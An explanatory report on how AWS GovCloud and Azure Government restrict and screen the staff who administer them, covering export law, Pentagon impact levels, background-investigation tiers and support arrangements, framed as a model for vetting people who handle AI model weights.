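# US-person-only government cloud regions as a model for screening the staff who administer AI model weights

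## What is a US-person-only cloud region?

A US-person-only cloud region is a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company sets aside for the US government and its contractors, where only people with a certain legal status may administer the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened one called GovCloud in August 2011, and Microsoft sells a rival called Azure Government. The technology is mostly the same as in the companies' ordinary regions. The main difference is who may work on it, which is restricted because of US export law.

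### Regions and the people who run them

A cloud customer rents computing power and storage over a network instead of buying servers. The provider keeps its servers in data centres, groups these into regions, and runs each region as one unit. The customer chooses which region stores its data.

Choosing an ordinary cloud region determines where data is stored but not who can log in to the machines, whereas a government region restricts both. Microsoft (2022), in a paper on export controls for Azure customers, notes that some of the operations staff with access to customer data may live in other countries or be foreign nationals. A firm could therefore keep every file in Virginia and still have an engineer in Europe repairing the server remotely.

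Operations staff keep a running system working. They replace failed disks, install updates, watch for alarms and log in to machines that malfunction. Others answer support tickets, which sometimes requires looking inside a customer's system. The group includes more than administrators. InfusionPoints, a consultancy, tells providers in *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), its commentary on the Pentagon's latest cloud rules, to count engineers, support teams, contractors, vendors and on-call staff based on whether they have meaningful electronic access, whatever their job title.

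"Access" can mean three things. Access to the building means being able to stand next to the hardware, as a cleaner or a technician who swaps disks can. Access to the machines, which the industry calls logical access, means being able to log in and run commands, which an engineer can do from another continent. Access to the customer's data means being able to read what the customer has stored. InfusionPoints explains that a provider can let a cleaner or a delivery driver into the building under escort, provided that the visitor has no electronic access. Escorting an engineer who is typing commands is harder, because the escort would have to understand the commands.

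In principle, the provider's staff need access to the building and the machines, and the customer alone decides who reads the data, but in practice the separation is incomplete. AWS says that in GovCloud it manages physical and logical access on its side of the boundary, while the customer controls which users can reach the content in its account. Microsoft acknowledges that system administrators may need access to unencrypted data to do their job, although they generally don't need to read it and are instructed not to.

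How close the provider's staff get to the data also depends on what the customer rents. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), written for military customers, describes the usual division of responsibility. When a customer rents bare infrastructure, the provider maintains the physical hardware, and the customer maintains the operating system and everything that runs on it. When a customer rents a finished application, such as hosted email, the provider maintains the hardware, the operating system and the application. A rule about who the provider's engineers are matters more in the second case, because they maintain the program that handles the messages.

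### US persons and US citizens

"US person" is a term of export law. For the arms-export rules, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines it as a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under a section of immigration law. Protected individuals include citizens, refugees and people granted asylum. The companion entry in the online edition of the code, eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, classes everyone else as a foreign person.

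An Indian engineer with a green card, which proves permanent residence, is a US person but not a US citizen. She can work as an administrator in a region that admits US persons, but not in one that admits only citizens.

Companies incorporated in the United States are also US persons, but their employees do not become US persons by working for them. Microsoft notes that a foreign national working legally in the United States on a work visa is still a foreign person.

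Cloud companies often shorten the definition of a US person. Microsoft's paper mentions citizens and green-card holders but leaves out refugees, while Boston College's guide to export terms, *Key Definitions*, includes them. The omission does little harm in a brochure, but it could do more in a hiring rule because employment law limits a company's freedom to turn refugees away.

### Why export law created the demand

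Two sets of US rules matter. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most commercial goods, including "dual-use" items with both civil and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military and intelligence items. Both also cover information. Under ITAR, the controlled "technical data" include whatever someone needs to design, build, operate or repair a defence article, so the rules cover a drawing of a missile fin as well as the fin itself.

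Under US export control law, an export does not have to cross a border. If a contractor in Texas shows an export-controlled drawing to a colleague who is a foreign person, the law treats the disclosure as an export to the colleague's country, and the contractor needs authorisation for it. Lawyers call this a deemed export. According to Boston College's guide, the EAR treats the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. ITAR treats it as going to every country in which the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residence. By contrast, Microsoft reports that Britain and the European Union do not require a licence for a transfer within a country merely because of the recipient's nationality.

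If the contractor uploads the drawing to a cloud server in Virginia and a foreign administrator of that server opens the file, the contractor may have made an unlicensed export without knowing it. The liability is likely to fall on the contractor, because the State Department regards whoever provided the access as the exporter. Microsoft tells its customers in the same paper that they are wholly responsible for their own compliance. A customer in that position has good reason to pay for a region with no foreign administrators.

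The law is less absolute than this suggests. Both departments have confirmed that a theoretical ability to access data does not count as a "release", the event that is treated as an export. Microsoft reads the EAR to mean that an administrator who has incidental access to a file but never learns its substance ordinarily has not received the data. ITAR seems stricter. A company needs authorisation before it gives a foreign person passwords, keys or other means that can enable access to unencrypted technical data, apparently whether or not the person then learns anything. Administrators hold such credentials, which would explain why the demand for US-person regions came from the arms-export rules in particular.

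Encryption offers a partial way around these restrictions. Under both sets of rules, sending or storing controlled data is not an export if the data are unclassified, strongly encrypted end to end, and not intentionally stored in any of 22 listed countries, including China and Russia. "End to end" means that the data stay encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's. ITAR also requires the intended recipient to be authorised to receive them. This works well for a contractor who only wants to store data in the cloud, but less well for one who wants to calculate the stresses on the missile fin there. A server ordinarily has to decrypt the drawing before it can compute anything with it, and the nationality of whoever administers the server then matters again.

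Most cloud customers never face this problem, because their data are business and financial records that export law does not control. The regions developed to serve the small group of customers with a legal risk they could not easily manage alone.

### From GovCloud to the classified regions

AWS opened GovCloud on 16 August 2011, with a single region on the west coast. AWS's announcement, *New – AWS GovCloud (US) Region – ITAR Compliant*, cited the arms-export rules (ITAR) as the motive and said they required data to be stored where only US persons have logical and physical access. The law is somewhat less strict, because a licence can also authorise a foreign person. AWS had commissioned an outside review of its ITAR compliance and reported a favourable result. To become customers, agencies had to sign a special agreement, and contractors had to show a need for access and meet the US-person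 requirement themselves.

According to the announcement, AWS made no changes to its usual systems or practices apart from the US-person restriction and a rule that virtual machines must run inside a private network. AWS compared the arrangement to a gateway with the notice "Please show your passport or green card before entering." GovCloud therefore began as a personnel rule that AWS added to an existing design. The company has since tightened that rule and now states that only US citizens administer the regions. It added a second region in 2018, according to its post for GovCloud's fifteenth anniversary (AWS, 2026). Customers may also run non-government work in GovCloud.

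Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Government, had seven dedicated regions in 2022, all in the United States and operated by screened US persons. Microsoft tells developers that it uses the same underlying technologies and has the same security controls as the global Azure cloud. Azure Government adds contractual commitments to store customer data in the United States and to give only screened US persons potential access to the systems that process the data. It also has its own sign-in addresses and lacks some features of the global cloud.

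For classified work, the separation goes much further. Microsoft runs Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret as "air-gapped" clouds, with no connection to the public internet, and AWS also runs classified infrastructure. Under the Pentagon's rules, a company needs a contract with a federal department or agency to host Secret data, and it must dedicate the whole infrastructure to that purpose, although the Pentagon expects the result to be a close copy of the commercial product.

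### Impact levels and FedRAMP

Accounts of these regions constantly refer to two grading systems. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services for the whole federal government, so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. It has long used three baselines, Low, Moderate and High, each a list of security controls that the provider must meet. The Pentagon adds its own requirements to a FedRAMP baseline and sorts its data into impact levels (IL) by sensitivity. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the Security Requirements Guide that providers must follow to host defence data, defines four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

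| Impact level | Data | FedRAMP baseline underneath | FedRAMP's new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Information cleared for public release, and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Moderate | Class C |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but a law or policy requires or permits safeguards | Moderate, plus Pentagon controls | Class C |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | High, plus Pentagon controls | Class D |
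| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, plus Pentagon controls and further ones for classified data | Class D |

The guide covers information up to Secret, and other policies govern anything above it. DISA first grants a service a provisional authorisation at a particular level. The official responsible for each military system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk of using that service. GovCloud holds provisional authorisations at IL4 and IL5.

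The last column of the table reflects a change in 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces the old baseline names with certification classes A to D, under rules that took effect on 4 July 2026 and that the programme will begin to enforce after 1 January 2027. Class A is a new entry tier, Class B is an updated Low, and Class C replaces Moderate (FedRAMP, 2026). AWS already writes "Class D (High)" for GovCloud, but most documents about government regions still use the old names.

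A FedRAMP High assessment does not by itself mean that a cloud is staffed only by US persons. Both Microsoft's ordinary Azure cloud and Azure Government have been assessed at that level, but Microsoft makes its contractual promise about screened US persons only for Azure Government. The Pentagon's levels include personnel rules, such as background investigations, which DISA revised in June 2026.

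The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Operations staff maintain the servers that hold the weights, and some of the models that AWS offers to government customers already run inside GovCloud. A developer of very capable models therefore has a problem much like the one facing the contractor with the missile drawings. It must decide who may log in to those servers and on what grounds to trust them.

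## What do the government's rules require of cloud operations staff?

An engineer who works on a Pentagon cloud above the lowest impact level needs the right legal status and a federal background investigation. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets both requirements in its Security Requirements Guide (SRG), which changes often. According to DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing Security*, the agency updates the guide quickly when necessary. Version 1 Release 2 (V1R2), from January 2025, required deeper investigations for more sensitive jobs. Release 7, dated 30 June 2026, raised the minimum level of investigation.

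### Legal status

V1R2 lets anyone, including foreign persons, work on IL2 systems. At IL4 and IL5, the provider may use only US citizens, US nationals and other US persons. A US national who is not a citizen is usually someone born in American Samoa. Only US citizens may work on systems at IL6, the Secret level.

DISA takes its definition of a US person from the arms-export rules but applies it to far more data than those rules cover. At IL4 and IL5, DISA bars foreign persons from all the controlled information and from the systems that store or process it. A foreign engineer with a login to a server holding soldiers' medical records would breach the rule even if she never opened a file. DISA reasons that operations staff normally have no permission to read customer data but can gain access to it through their duties. Microsoft nonetheless used foreign engineers under escort, an arrangement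 that the Pentagon restricted in September 2025, as ProPublica reported.

### Grading the job

The depth of the background investigation depends on the job. V1R2 builds on two personnel security (PS) controls in the FedRAMP baseline, PS-2 and PS-3. Under PS-2, the provider must give every position a risk grade and set screening criteria for the people who fill it. Under PS-3, it must screen them before they get access and again at intervals the customer sets.

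The grades follow the policy of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service. Under this policy, a post's grade depends on its duties, the level of supervision, the sensitivity of the information, and how far the effects of misconduct could spread, from a single agency to the whole government. There are two scales. One rates risk to the public's trust in government as low, moderate or high. The other rates potential harm to national security, and its grades include non-sensitive, noncritical-sensitive and critical-sensitive.

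As DISA describes the policy, anyone with access to controlled or classified information fills a high-risk or critical-sensitive post. The grade can drop one step, to moderate-risk or noncritical-sensitive, if someone in a higher-graded post does a technical review of the work. For example, a senior engineer who changes a storage system on her own authority holds a high-risk post. A junior engineer who changes the same system under her technical review may hold only a moderate-risk post, so he can qualify with a lighter investigation.

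The provider grades its own posts. To obtain a provisional authorisation from DISA, it must show that its grades are equivalent to OPM's.

### From the grade to the investigation

The federal government has used five tiers of investigation, which do not form a single scale. Tier 1 is for low-risk posts. Tiers 2 and 4 are for moderate-risk and high-risk public-trust posts, respectively. Tiers 3 and 5 are for national-security posts, with Tier 3 supporting a Secret clearance and Tier 5 a Top Secret clearance. The table shows the minimum investigation for provider staff with access to the systems. Its last column is based on InfusionPoints' account of Release 7.

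| Impact level | Legal status | Investigation under V1R2 (January 2025) | Minimum under Release 7 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL4 | US citizen, US national or other US person | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| IL5 | US citizen, US national or other US person | Tier 2 without access to customer data, Tier 4 with it | Tier 3 |
| IL6 | US citizen | Tier 3 and a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 if misconduct could have government-wide or worldwide effects | Tier 3, plus eligibility for classified access and a need to know |

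V1R2 relaxes the requirement where the provider limits what its administrators can do. "Just-in-time" access gives an administrator special rights only while a task lasts, and "just enough" access limits those rights to what the task needs. If an IL5 provider uses either method for work that involves customer data, the supervising administrator must have a Tier 4 investigation, but the subordinate needs only Tier 2. At IL6, the corresponding requirements for work with government-wide or worldwide impact are Tier 5 for the supervisor and Tier 3 for the subordinate.

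The grading rule and the minimums are not fully consistent. Under the grading rule, an unsupervised engineer with access to controlled information fills a high-risk post, which would normally call for Tier 4. IL4 systems hold controlled information, yet V1R2 sets the IL4 minimum at Tier 2. The customer can demand a deeper investigation if it sees additional risk.

The provider's staff also need a Tier 5 investigation if the servers are in a shared space where unescorted entry requires one. Cleaners and maintenance workers with no electronic access need Tier 2 to move unescorted around IL4 and IL5 equipment, and Tier 3 around IL6 equipment. An IL6 provider must also have at least five people with Tier 5 investigations to attend higher-level meetings with the government.

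V1R2 also regulates how administrators log in. At IL4, they need multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a one-time code. At IL5, they need a hardware token, and the provider must dedicate the authentication system to its government infrastructure, so it cannot extend the one from its commercial cloud. A separate Pentagon instruction calls for an even stronger credential from a government-approved issuer, but DISA acknowledges that the Pentagon does not currently enforce this on cloud providers' administrators. At IL6, administrators must use the token for SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network.

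The rules on competence are looser. The Pentagon sets experience, training and certification standards for its own cyber workforce, and DISA applies them to commercial providers only at IL6. It decided not to apply them at lower levels because it is hard to change how a company with many other customers hires and trains people. Commercial providers must still train their security personnel, and assessors check that they do. But at IL4 and IL5, the provider largely decides whether a screened engineer is competent enough for the job.

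### What Release 7 changed

According to InfusionPoints, Release 7 makes Tier 3 the minimum for everyone with system access at IL4, IL5 and IL6. This changes little at IL6. At IL4 it affects every worker with only a Tier 2 investigation, and at IL5 it affects staff who previously qualified with Tier 2 because they had no access to customer data or worked under a supervisor. These workers now need a Tier 3 investigation, which is designed for national-security posts.

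Release 7 also defines a cloud service provider's (CSP's) administrators broadly: "ALL CSP PERSONNEL ARE CONSIDERED ADMINISTRATORS who have access to the information systems." Read very literally, this clumsy sentence could cover everyone the provider employs. InfusionPoints interprets it as covering everyone with meaningful electronic access, including people who only monitor a system, and concedes that each provider will have to work out what "access" means in its own architecture.

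On that reading, a provider can no longer limit the number of Tier 3 investigations by restricting administrator rights to a few people. InfusionPoints warns that shared tools, central support queues and automation can bring more people within the rule. For example, a support engineer for the commercial cloud may pick up a ticket from a queue that also serves the government region. If the ticket lets her see the government system, she needs a Tier 3 investigation, even though she isn't in a privileged user group.

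The legal-status rules appear to be unchanged. InfusionPoints lists citizenship among the extra conditions for IL6, so a green-card holder apparently remains eligible at IL4 and IL5 if an agency will have her investigated. InfusionPoints does not say whether IL5 staff with access to customer data still need a Tier 4 investigation. Tier 4 is deeper than Tier 3, so it would be odd if the new minimum lowered the standard for them.

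Providers do not necessarily have to remove unscreened staff at once. Federal security programmes let providers record known gaps in a "plan of action and milestones", which names someone responsible for each gap and a date for closing it. InfusionPoints advises providers to list staff without a Tier 3 investigation in this plan and to agree any interim access with the authorising official, who accepts the risk on the government's behalf. It also urges the Pentagon to phase in the requirement, because providers do not control how quickly the government investigates people.

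InfusionPoints sells reviews that prepare providers for this assessment, so it has a commercial reason to read the rule broadly, and it quotes only that one sentence of DISA's text on administrators. The sources also disagree about which release is current. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a vendor's guide, lists Release 6 of December 2025 as current, but also mentions a DISA library entry from August 2026. InfusionPoints cites Release 7 and DISA's revision history, both dated 30 June 2026, so Knox's guide is probably out of date.

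### What a Tier 3 investigation checks

A Tier 3 investigation begins with a questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. The applicant lists past homes, jobs and schools, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, foreign travel, arrests, drug use and debts. Investigators compare the answers with FBI fingerprint and name records, credit reports, local police records, and information from employers and schools. They usually interview the applicant only if something in the records needs explaining. Government adjudicators then decide whether the person is suitable for the post or eligible for a clearance.

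Smith (2026), in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting for cleared contractors in its industrial security programme. Continuous vetting includes automated record checks, and DCSA also asks each contractor for an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level of clearance. An IL4 engineer with a Tier 3 investigation but no clearance may fall outside this programme. Under V1R2, the customer would then decide how often the provider must rescreen the engineer.

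A federal agency has to sponsor any request for a Tier 3 investigation, and DCSA normally carries out the investigation, so a company cannot buy one as it would a commercial background check. A commercial firm can search court records and confirm a degree, but it generally cannot search the government's investigative files, and it cannot make the government's decision about the person.

V1R2 explicitly requires agencies to conduct their own investigations of the provider's staff or accept those that another agency has already made. Military customers must also settle in their contracts which investigations the staff need and how to fund them. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), the companion guide for those customers, includes a table of security controls to address in the contract or service agreement.

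A new provider may need screened staff to win government work, but may be unable to get its staff screened until it has that work. One option is to hire people whose earlier background investigations an agency will accept, although established providers want to hire them too.

### Criminal-justice and tax data

Some civilian data come with separate checks. The FBI's security policy for criminal-justice information, such as fingerprints and criminal histories, requires fingerprint-based record checks for people who have unescorted access to unencrypted records, including a cloud provider's staff. The FBI's *Requirements Companion Document* (2024) divides the policy's requirements between the police agency and the cloud provider according to which has the technical capability to meet each one. The FBI can impose sanctions for breaches of its top-priority controls as soon as it publishes those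 controls, while many newer requirements begin with a period without sanctions.

The Internal Revenue Service's Publication 1075 sets the rules for federal tax information. It requires a fingerprint check, a check with local police and proof that staff may legally work in the United States, and it forbids contractors to access the data from abroad. A provider that serves the army, a police force and a state tax office from the same region may therefore have to put one engineer through several overlapping checks.

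### Who verifies compliance

The provider describes how it meets each control in a system security plan, including how it grades posts and screens staff. It then hires an accredited outside firm to check whether the plan is accurate. For the staffing controls, the assessor typically reads the screening procedures, interviews the responsible managers and inspects a selection of personnel records. V1R2 specifies that the assessment evaluates the provider's processes; DISA does not investigate every engineer itself.

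FedRAMP's assessment provides much of the evidence for the Pentagon's. Schellman, a firm that performs such assessments, notes that DISA has defined how far a FedRAMP authorisation counts towards IL4, IL5 and IL6. DISA's authorising official reviews the results and decides whether to grant the provisional authorisation. AWS's page *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* calls this authorisation a reusable certification, because each new military customer can rely on it.

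Each military customer's own authorising official must also approve the service before the customer starts using it, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a website that republishes the Pentagon's security checklists. That official relies on DISA's authorisation and its supporting documents, so an omission in the provider's plan can affect every customer.

This system is weak partly because the provider writes the plan and pays the assessor, who therefore has a commercial interest in keeping the client. A plan can also describe the screened team accurately but omit a vendor or emergency procedure that brings in people outside it. InfusionPoints tells providers to trace every such vendor and procedure and compare them with the staffing described in their authorisation documents.

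FedRAMP's 2026 rules call for more frequent evidence in some areas. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires providers to keep reviewing whether their training works, including role-specific training for people in high-risk jobs. This adds to the existing controls on training and on the agreements staff sign before receiving access.

Agencies also vary in how well they supervise providers after approval. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined eight cloud systems at the State Department, the Department of Transportation, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) reports that the agencies had fully implemented three key security practices for only three of the systems. The staffing rules depend on agencies making sure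 that their contractors comply, which the review covered, although it did not look at staffing or the Pentagon.

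## How do AWS GovCloud and Azure Government staff their operations?

AWS and Microsoft both say that foreign staff cannot log in to their government regions, but they word the restriction differently. AWS admits only US citizens, while Microsoft promises "screened US persons" and says it verifies their citizenship as well. The companies have also handled customer support differently. Until June 2026, AWS could send a GovCloud customer's support case to an engineer abroad.

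| | AWS GovCloud | Azure Government |
|---|---|---|
| Who may administer the systems | US citizens | Screened US persons, whose citizenship Microsoft says it verifies |
| Where these staff work | In the United States | Not part of the commitment as Microsoft describes it |
| Who answers technical support cases | US citizens in the United States, by default since June 2026 | Screened US persons, although foreign specialists may help if a case needs no access |
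| Who answers billing questions | Possibly staff outside the GovCloud team | Screened US persons, according to the support plans |
| Published screening | Proof of citizenship and unspecified vetting | Company checks, proof of citizenship and a Tier 3 investigation |
| Status of the promise | Contract term for access to the systems, stated practice for support | Contract term for access to the systems, listed feature of every support plan |
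| Who may hold an account | US persons at US organisations | Government bodies and their partners, after an eligibility check |

Neither company appears to have published how many people administer its government regions or answer support cases about them. AWS mentions a dedicated support team but not its size. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many screened specialists either company has for a particular service, or how many are on duty at night.

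### AWS's citizen-only rule

AWS's limit applies to both physical and logical access. According to AWS's user guide, only "vetted U.S. citizens" administer GovCloud, using access controls separate from those of other AWS regions. An engineer who repairs servers in an ordinary region therefore cannot use the same access rights in GovCloud, even if she is a citizen.

GovCloud customers also need a separate account ID and credentials. These do not work in the ordinary AWS regions, and ordinary AWS credentials do not work in GovCloud. AWS has also isolated GovCloud's authentication, the system that checks who is logging in, from Amazon.com's. This separation supports the staffing rule, because if one authentication system served both clouds, the people who ran it might be able to create or alter GovCloud logins, and AWS would have to limit that team to US citizens as well.

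The citizen-only staffing rule covers every GovCloud customer, whatever data they store. In its guidance on choosing between GovCloud and the ordinary regions, AWS explains that it cannot see what customers upload and therefore treats all customer data in GovCloud as regulated. The same rule applies to a city's parking records and a contractor's missile drawings. AWS also doesn't have to check, before each repair, whether the affected server holds export-controlled data.

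This protection does not cover some of the data fields that customers fill in, such as the names of storage containers. AWS lists these fields in its user guide as outside the "ITAR boundary" and tells customers not to put export-controlled data in them. A contractor can store a controlled missile drawing in a container but should not put the missile's specifications in the container's name.

AWS advertises the citizen rule and also commits to it by contract. The *AWS GovCloud (US) Addendum* from Mission Cloud, a company that manages GovCloud accounts for others, reproduces the terms that apply to its customers. Under these terms, AWS will maintain physical and logical controls on access to the data centres, servers, networking equipment and host software it uses to provide GovCloud. Among AWS personnel, including contractors, only US citizens may have access.

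However, the contract does not guarantee that foreign persons will be kept out. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" under security standards "designed to" achieve the citizen-only limit. If a non-citizen gained access despite sensible controls, AWS could argue that it kept its promise. Another sentence makes the network electronically accessible to employees, contractors and "any other person as necessary to provide the Services." The citizen limit presumably still applies to AWS's own personnel, but the drafting is loose for a term that customers rely on.

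The same terms do not require the citizens to work in the United States, although AWS's guidance states that they do. The terms also do not mention a background investigation. They require one only indirectly, because AWS promises commercially reasonable efforts to keep its FedRAMP and Pentagon authorisations, and DISA requires investigations of staff at IL4 and IL5. The user guide does not define "vetted".

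One of AWS's compliance pages limits access by its personnel to "US Persons", a term that includes green-card holders, but the contract and the user guide both specify citizens. AWS probably took the compliance page's broader term from export law. Its citizen rule is stricter than the arms-export rules or the Pentagon's rules for IL4 and IL5.

### AWS's change to customer support

A support engineer can often solve a problem without logging in to the restricted systems. For example, if a contractor's program can no longer read its files because someone changed a permission setting, the engineer can ask for the error message and explain which setting to change. If that does not work, someone may have to inspect the systems directly.

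Before June 2026, AWS could assign a GovCloud support case to an engineer outside the United States who knew the relevant service. If the case required access to restricted resources, US-based engineers were available to help. This let AWS use its worldwide support staff, including those who could handle a night-time emergency in Virginia during their own working day, without giving them access to GovCloud.

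This arrangement could slow down a difficult case, because an engineer abroad had to bring in a US-based colleague once the work required access. Customers also had to be careful about what they sent to the support team, because the rule covered only access to the servers. A contractor who pasted details from a missile drawing into a support ticket would presumably have disclosed them to a foreign person, even though that engineer never logged in to GovCloud.

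On 25 June 2026, AWS announced that technical cases now go by default to US citizens on US soil at any hour. According to the notice from AWS (2026), full-time employees handle the cases "exclusively". These engineers have the permissions and tools to work directly in GovCloud, so AWS expects them to diagnose faults faster. AWS verifies their citizenship and trains them to comply with the arms-export rules.

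AWS is more cautious in the accompanying blog post, where it promises to make "every reasonable effort" to keep each case with US citizens in the United States from start to finish, and calls the new support a "general practice". This wording would allow an exception if, for example, only an engineer abroad understood a rare fault. AWS does not explain in the post when it would make an exception or whether it would tell the customer.

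The terms that Mission Cloud reproduces do not cover who answers support cases, so customers on those terms appear to be relying on AWS's stated practice rather than a contractual right. If AWS made an exception and let a foreign engineer help with a case, its contractual limit on access would still apply. The engineer could give advice but should not be able to log in to AWS's side of GovCloud.

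AWS has also been slow to update its documentation to reflect the change. In August 2026, AWS still said on its FAQ page that engineers outside the United States might receive customers' support cases by default.

Billing remains outside the new arrangement. Each GovCloud account is tied to an ordinary AWS account for payment, and staff outside the GovCloud team may handle questions about invoices, payment methods and combining accounts. Customers can view GovCloud usage reports only through the ordinary account. Some data on how much a customer uses GovCloud is therefore held outside the citizen-only region, although the customer's stored files remain inside it.

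### Azure's screened US persons

Microsoft promises by contract that only screened US persons will have "potential" access to customer data, so the promise covers an engineer who could reach the data but never does. As Microsoft describes it, the promise does not require these staff to work in the United States, and a US citizen who lives in London is still a US person.

Microsoft has changed how it describes who meets this standard. *Raising the Bar* (Kramer, 2016), a post by a Microsoft vice-president, listed proof of US citizenship among the checks for everyone who operates Azure Government. Microsoft required only proof that staff were US persons, according to its July 2019 blog post *Managing export controls in Azure and Azure Government*. In its more recent security guide for Azure Government, Microsoft again says it validates the citizenship of all support and operations staff before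 they get access to the systems.

The difference affects green-card holders. If Microsoft's contract promises only that staff with access will be US persons, Microsoft could give a green-card holder access without breaching it, although this would depart from the procedure in the security guide. AWS's contract would not allow this.

The security guide also sets out the background checks:

| Check | Who gets it | When | What it covers |
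|---|---|---|---|
| New-hire check | Staff of ordinary Azure and Azure Government | On hiring | Highest degree, seven years of employment and criminal history, Social Security number, and three government lists of sanctioned or restricted parties |
| Cloud screen | Staff of ordinary Azure and Azure Government | Every two years | The same as the new-hire check, without education and employment |
| Citizenship | Azure Government staff | On hiring | Proof of US citizenship |
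| Criminal-justice check | Azure Government staff | After a state signs an agreement covering criminal-justice data | Fingerprints against an FBI database, criminal records and credit |
| Tier 3 investigation | Azure Government staff | After a sponsoring agency signs a contract | A detailed investigation based on Standard Form 86 |

Microsoft says the first two checks apply to its Azure employees in the United States, so an engineer there who works on the ordinary cloud has already passed them. If she moves to Azure Government, Microsoft has to confirm her citizenship, and the government has to complete its part of the screening.

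Microsoft adopted this level of investigation for all Azure Government operators long before the Pentagon made it the minimum. Kramer announced in July 2016 that every operator would undergo a National Agency Check with Law and Credit (the government's name at the time for the Tier 3 investigation), repeated every five years. The Pentagon's guide at the time accepted a different, moderate-risk investigation for some posts. With one standard for everyone, Microsoft could move operators between posts without checking whether the new one required a deeper investigation.

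Release 7 should therefore require fewer new investigations at Microsoft than at a provider that relied on Tier 2. But this depends on whether the people Microsoft counts as operators include everyone covered by Release 7's broad definition of an administrator.

The checks also apply only to the person who logs in. Microsoft let unscreened foreign engineers give instructions to screened "digital escorts", so a screened person did not necessarily decide which commands to enter. Staffing also differs among Microsoft's government products. ProPublica also found foreign engineers working on the Government Community Cloud, a separate service that FedRAMP approved for data of moderate sensitivity.

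### Who answers Azure Government's support cases

Microsoft lists "Support provided by screened US persons" in all four of its Azure Government support plans, including the free Basic plan, which covers only billing and subscription problems. At AWS, the staff who answer billing questions may work outside the GovCloud team. Microsoft promises to respond to a critical fault within one hour under its two most expensive Azure plans. Azure Government Secret has separate support arrangements.

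Microsoft has limited management of the government environment to screened US persons, but it has allowed foreign specialists to join product support cases that require no access to the environment. For example, if an agency's copy of Word will not print, Microsoft can pass the case between offices in different time zones, and a foreign Word specialist may help. An agency that wants a US-based government support engineer can ask the support team to escalate the case.

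This resembles AWS's arrangement before June 2026 and carries the same risk that a customer will include sensitive information in the ticket. It is also hard to reconcile with the promise in the current support plans. Perhaps a screened engineer keeps responsibility for the case and consults a foreign colleague, but the support page has no explanation. US Cloud, which competes with Microsoft for Azure support contracts, advertises round-the-clock support by US citizens and claims that Microsoft does not guarantee this. US Cloud has an obvious interest in making that claim, but an agency that needs the guarantee would be wise to get it in writing.

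### How a Microsoft engineer gets access to customer data

Even after passing the background checks, an Azure Government engineer has no standing access to customer data. Microsoft grants access "just in time", for a single incident or maintenance job and for a limited period. Its security guide says the same controls apply to ordinary Azure and to outside vendors' engineers. Customers can add Customer Lockbox, which requires their approval before an engineer can access their data.

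Suppose an agency's payroll database keeps returning errors and its staff cannot find the cause. An employee opens a ticket in the Azure portal, the website where customers manage their services, and Microsoft assigns it to a support engineer. Microsoft says the engineer first tries to solve the problem using standard tools and data that the service generates about itself, and that most support cases never require access to customer data.

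If these tools are not enough, the engineer asks the just-in-time system for additional permissions. Sometimes the support engineer passes the problem to the team that develops and runs the service, and an engineer on that team makes the request instead.

The just-in-time system considers which resources the request covers, what level of permission the engineer needs, and how securely she has logged in. Some requests also require approval from someone else at Microsoft, such as the head of the support team or an engineering manager. Microsoft does not list nationality among the factors, but it verifies citizenship before giving staff access to Azure Government, so the system presumably relies on that earlier check.

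If the engineer needs direct access to the payroll data and the agency has turned on Customer Lockbox, the agency must approve the request too. A request for particular resources goes to the owner of the Azure subscription that contains them or to someone with a special approver role. A request that covers the agency's whole user directory goes to a global administrator, who has the highest level of control over the directory.

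The approver receives an email with a link to the request. She can open the original ticket to see why the engineer needs access, and then approve or deny the request. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

Access lasts for the period stated in the request, which the approver can see before deciding. Microsoft does not specify a standard period for Azure. In Power Platform, its tools for building business applications, Microsoft gives engineers eight hours of access after approval, then revokes it automatically.

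The engineer uses temporary credentials and confirms her identity with a smartcard. She must also work from a Secure Admin Workstation, a computer that permits only selected activities and gives her no administrator rights. Only specific users can log in to each workstation. These measures make it harder for someone with a stolen password to pose as the engineer, and they limit the software through which an attacker could take over her session.

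The agency's logs show when Microsoft created the Lockbox request and whether the agency approved it, denied it or let it expire. Microsoft's incident record must include the reason for the access, the approval and the data the engineer accessed. The agency can check its own decisions, but it depends largely on Microsoft's records for a full account of what the engineer did next. An outside auditor reviews whether Microsoft has established procedures for this kind of temporary access.

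### When Customer Lockbox does not apply

In an emergency, such as a major outage or a security incident, Microsoft's engineers can act to restore a service or prevent data loss without sending the customer a Lockbox request for approval. Microsoft says that these events are rare and usually do not require access to customer data. Legal demands, such as warrants, do not trigger a Lockbox request either.

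An engineer may also see customer data by accident. For example, a network engineer who records traffic on a device to investigate a fault might capture some of a customer's data. Microsoft considers it unlikely that this would expose a meaningful amount. The nationality check matters most to Azure Government customers in these situations, because they have no chance to refuse access.

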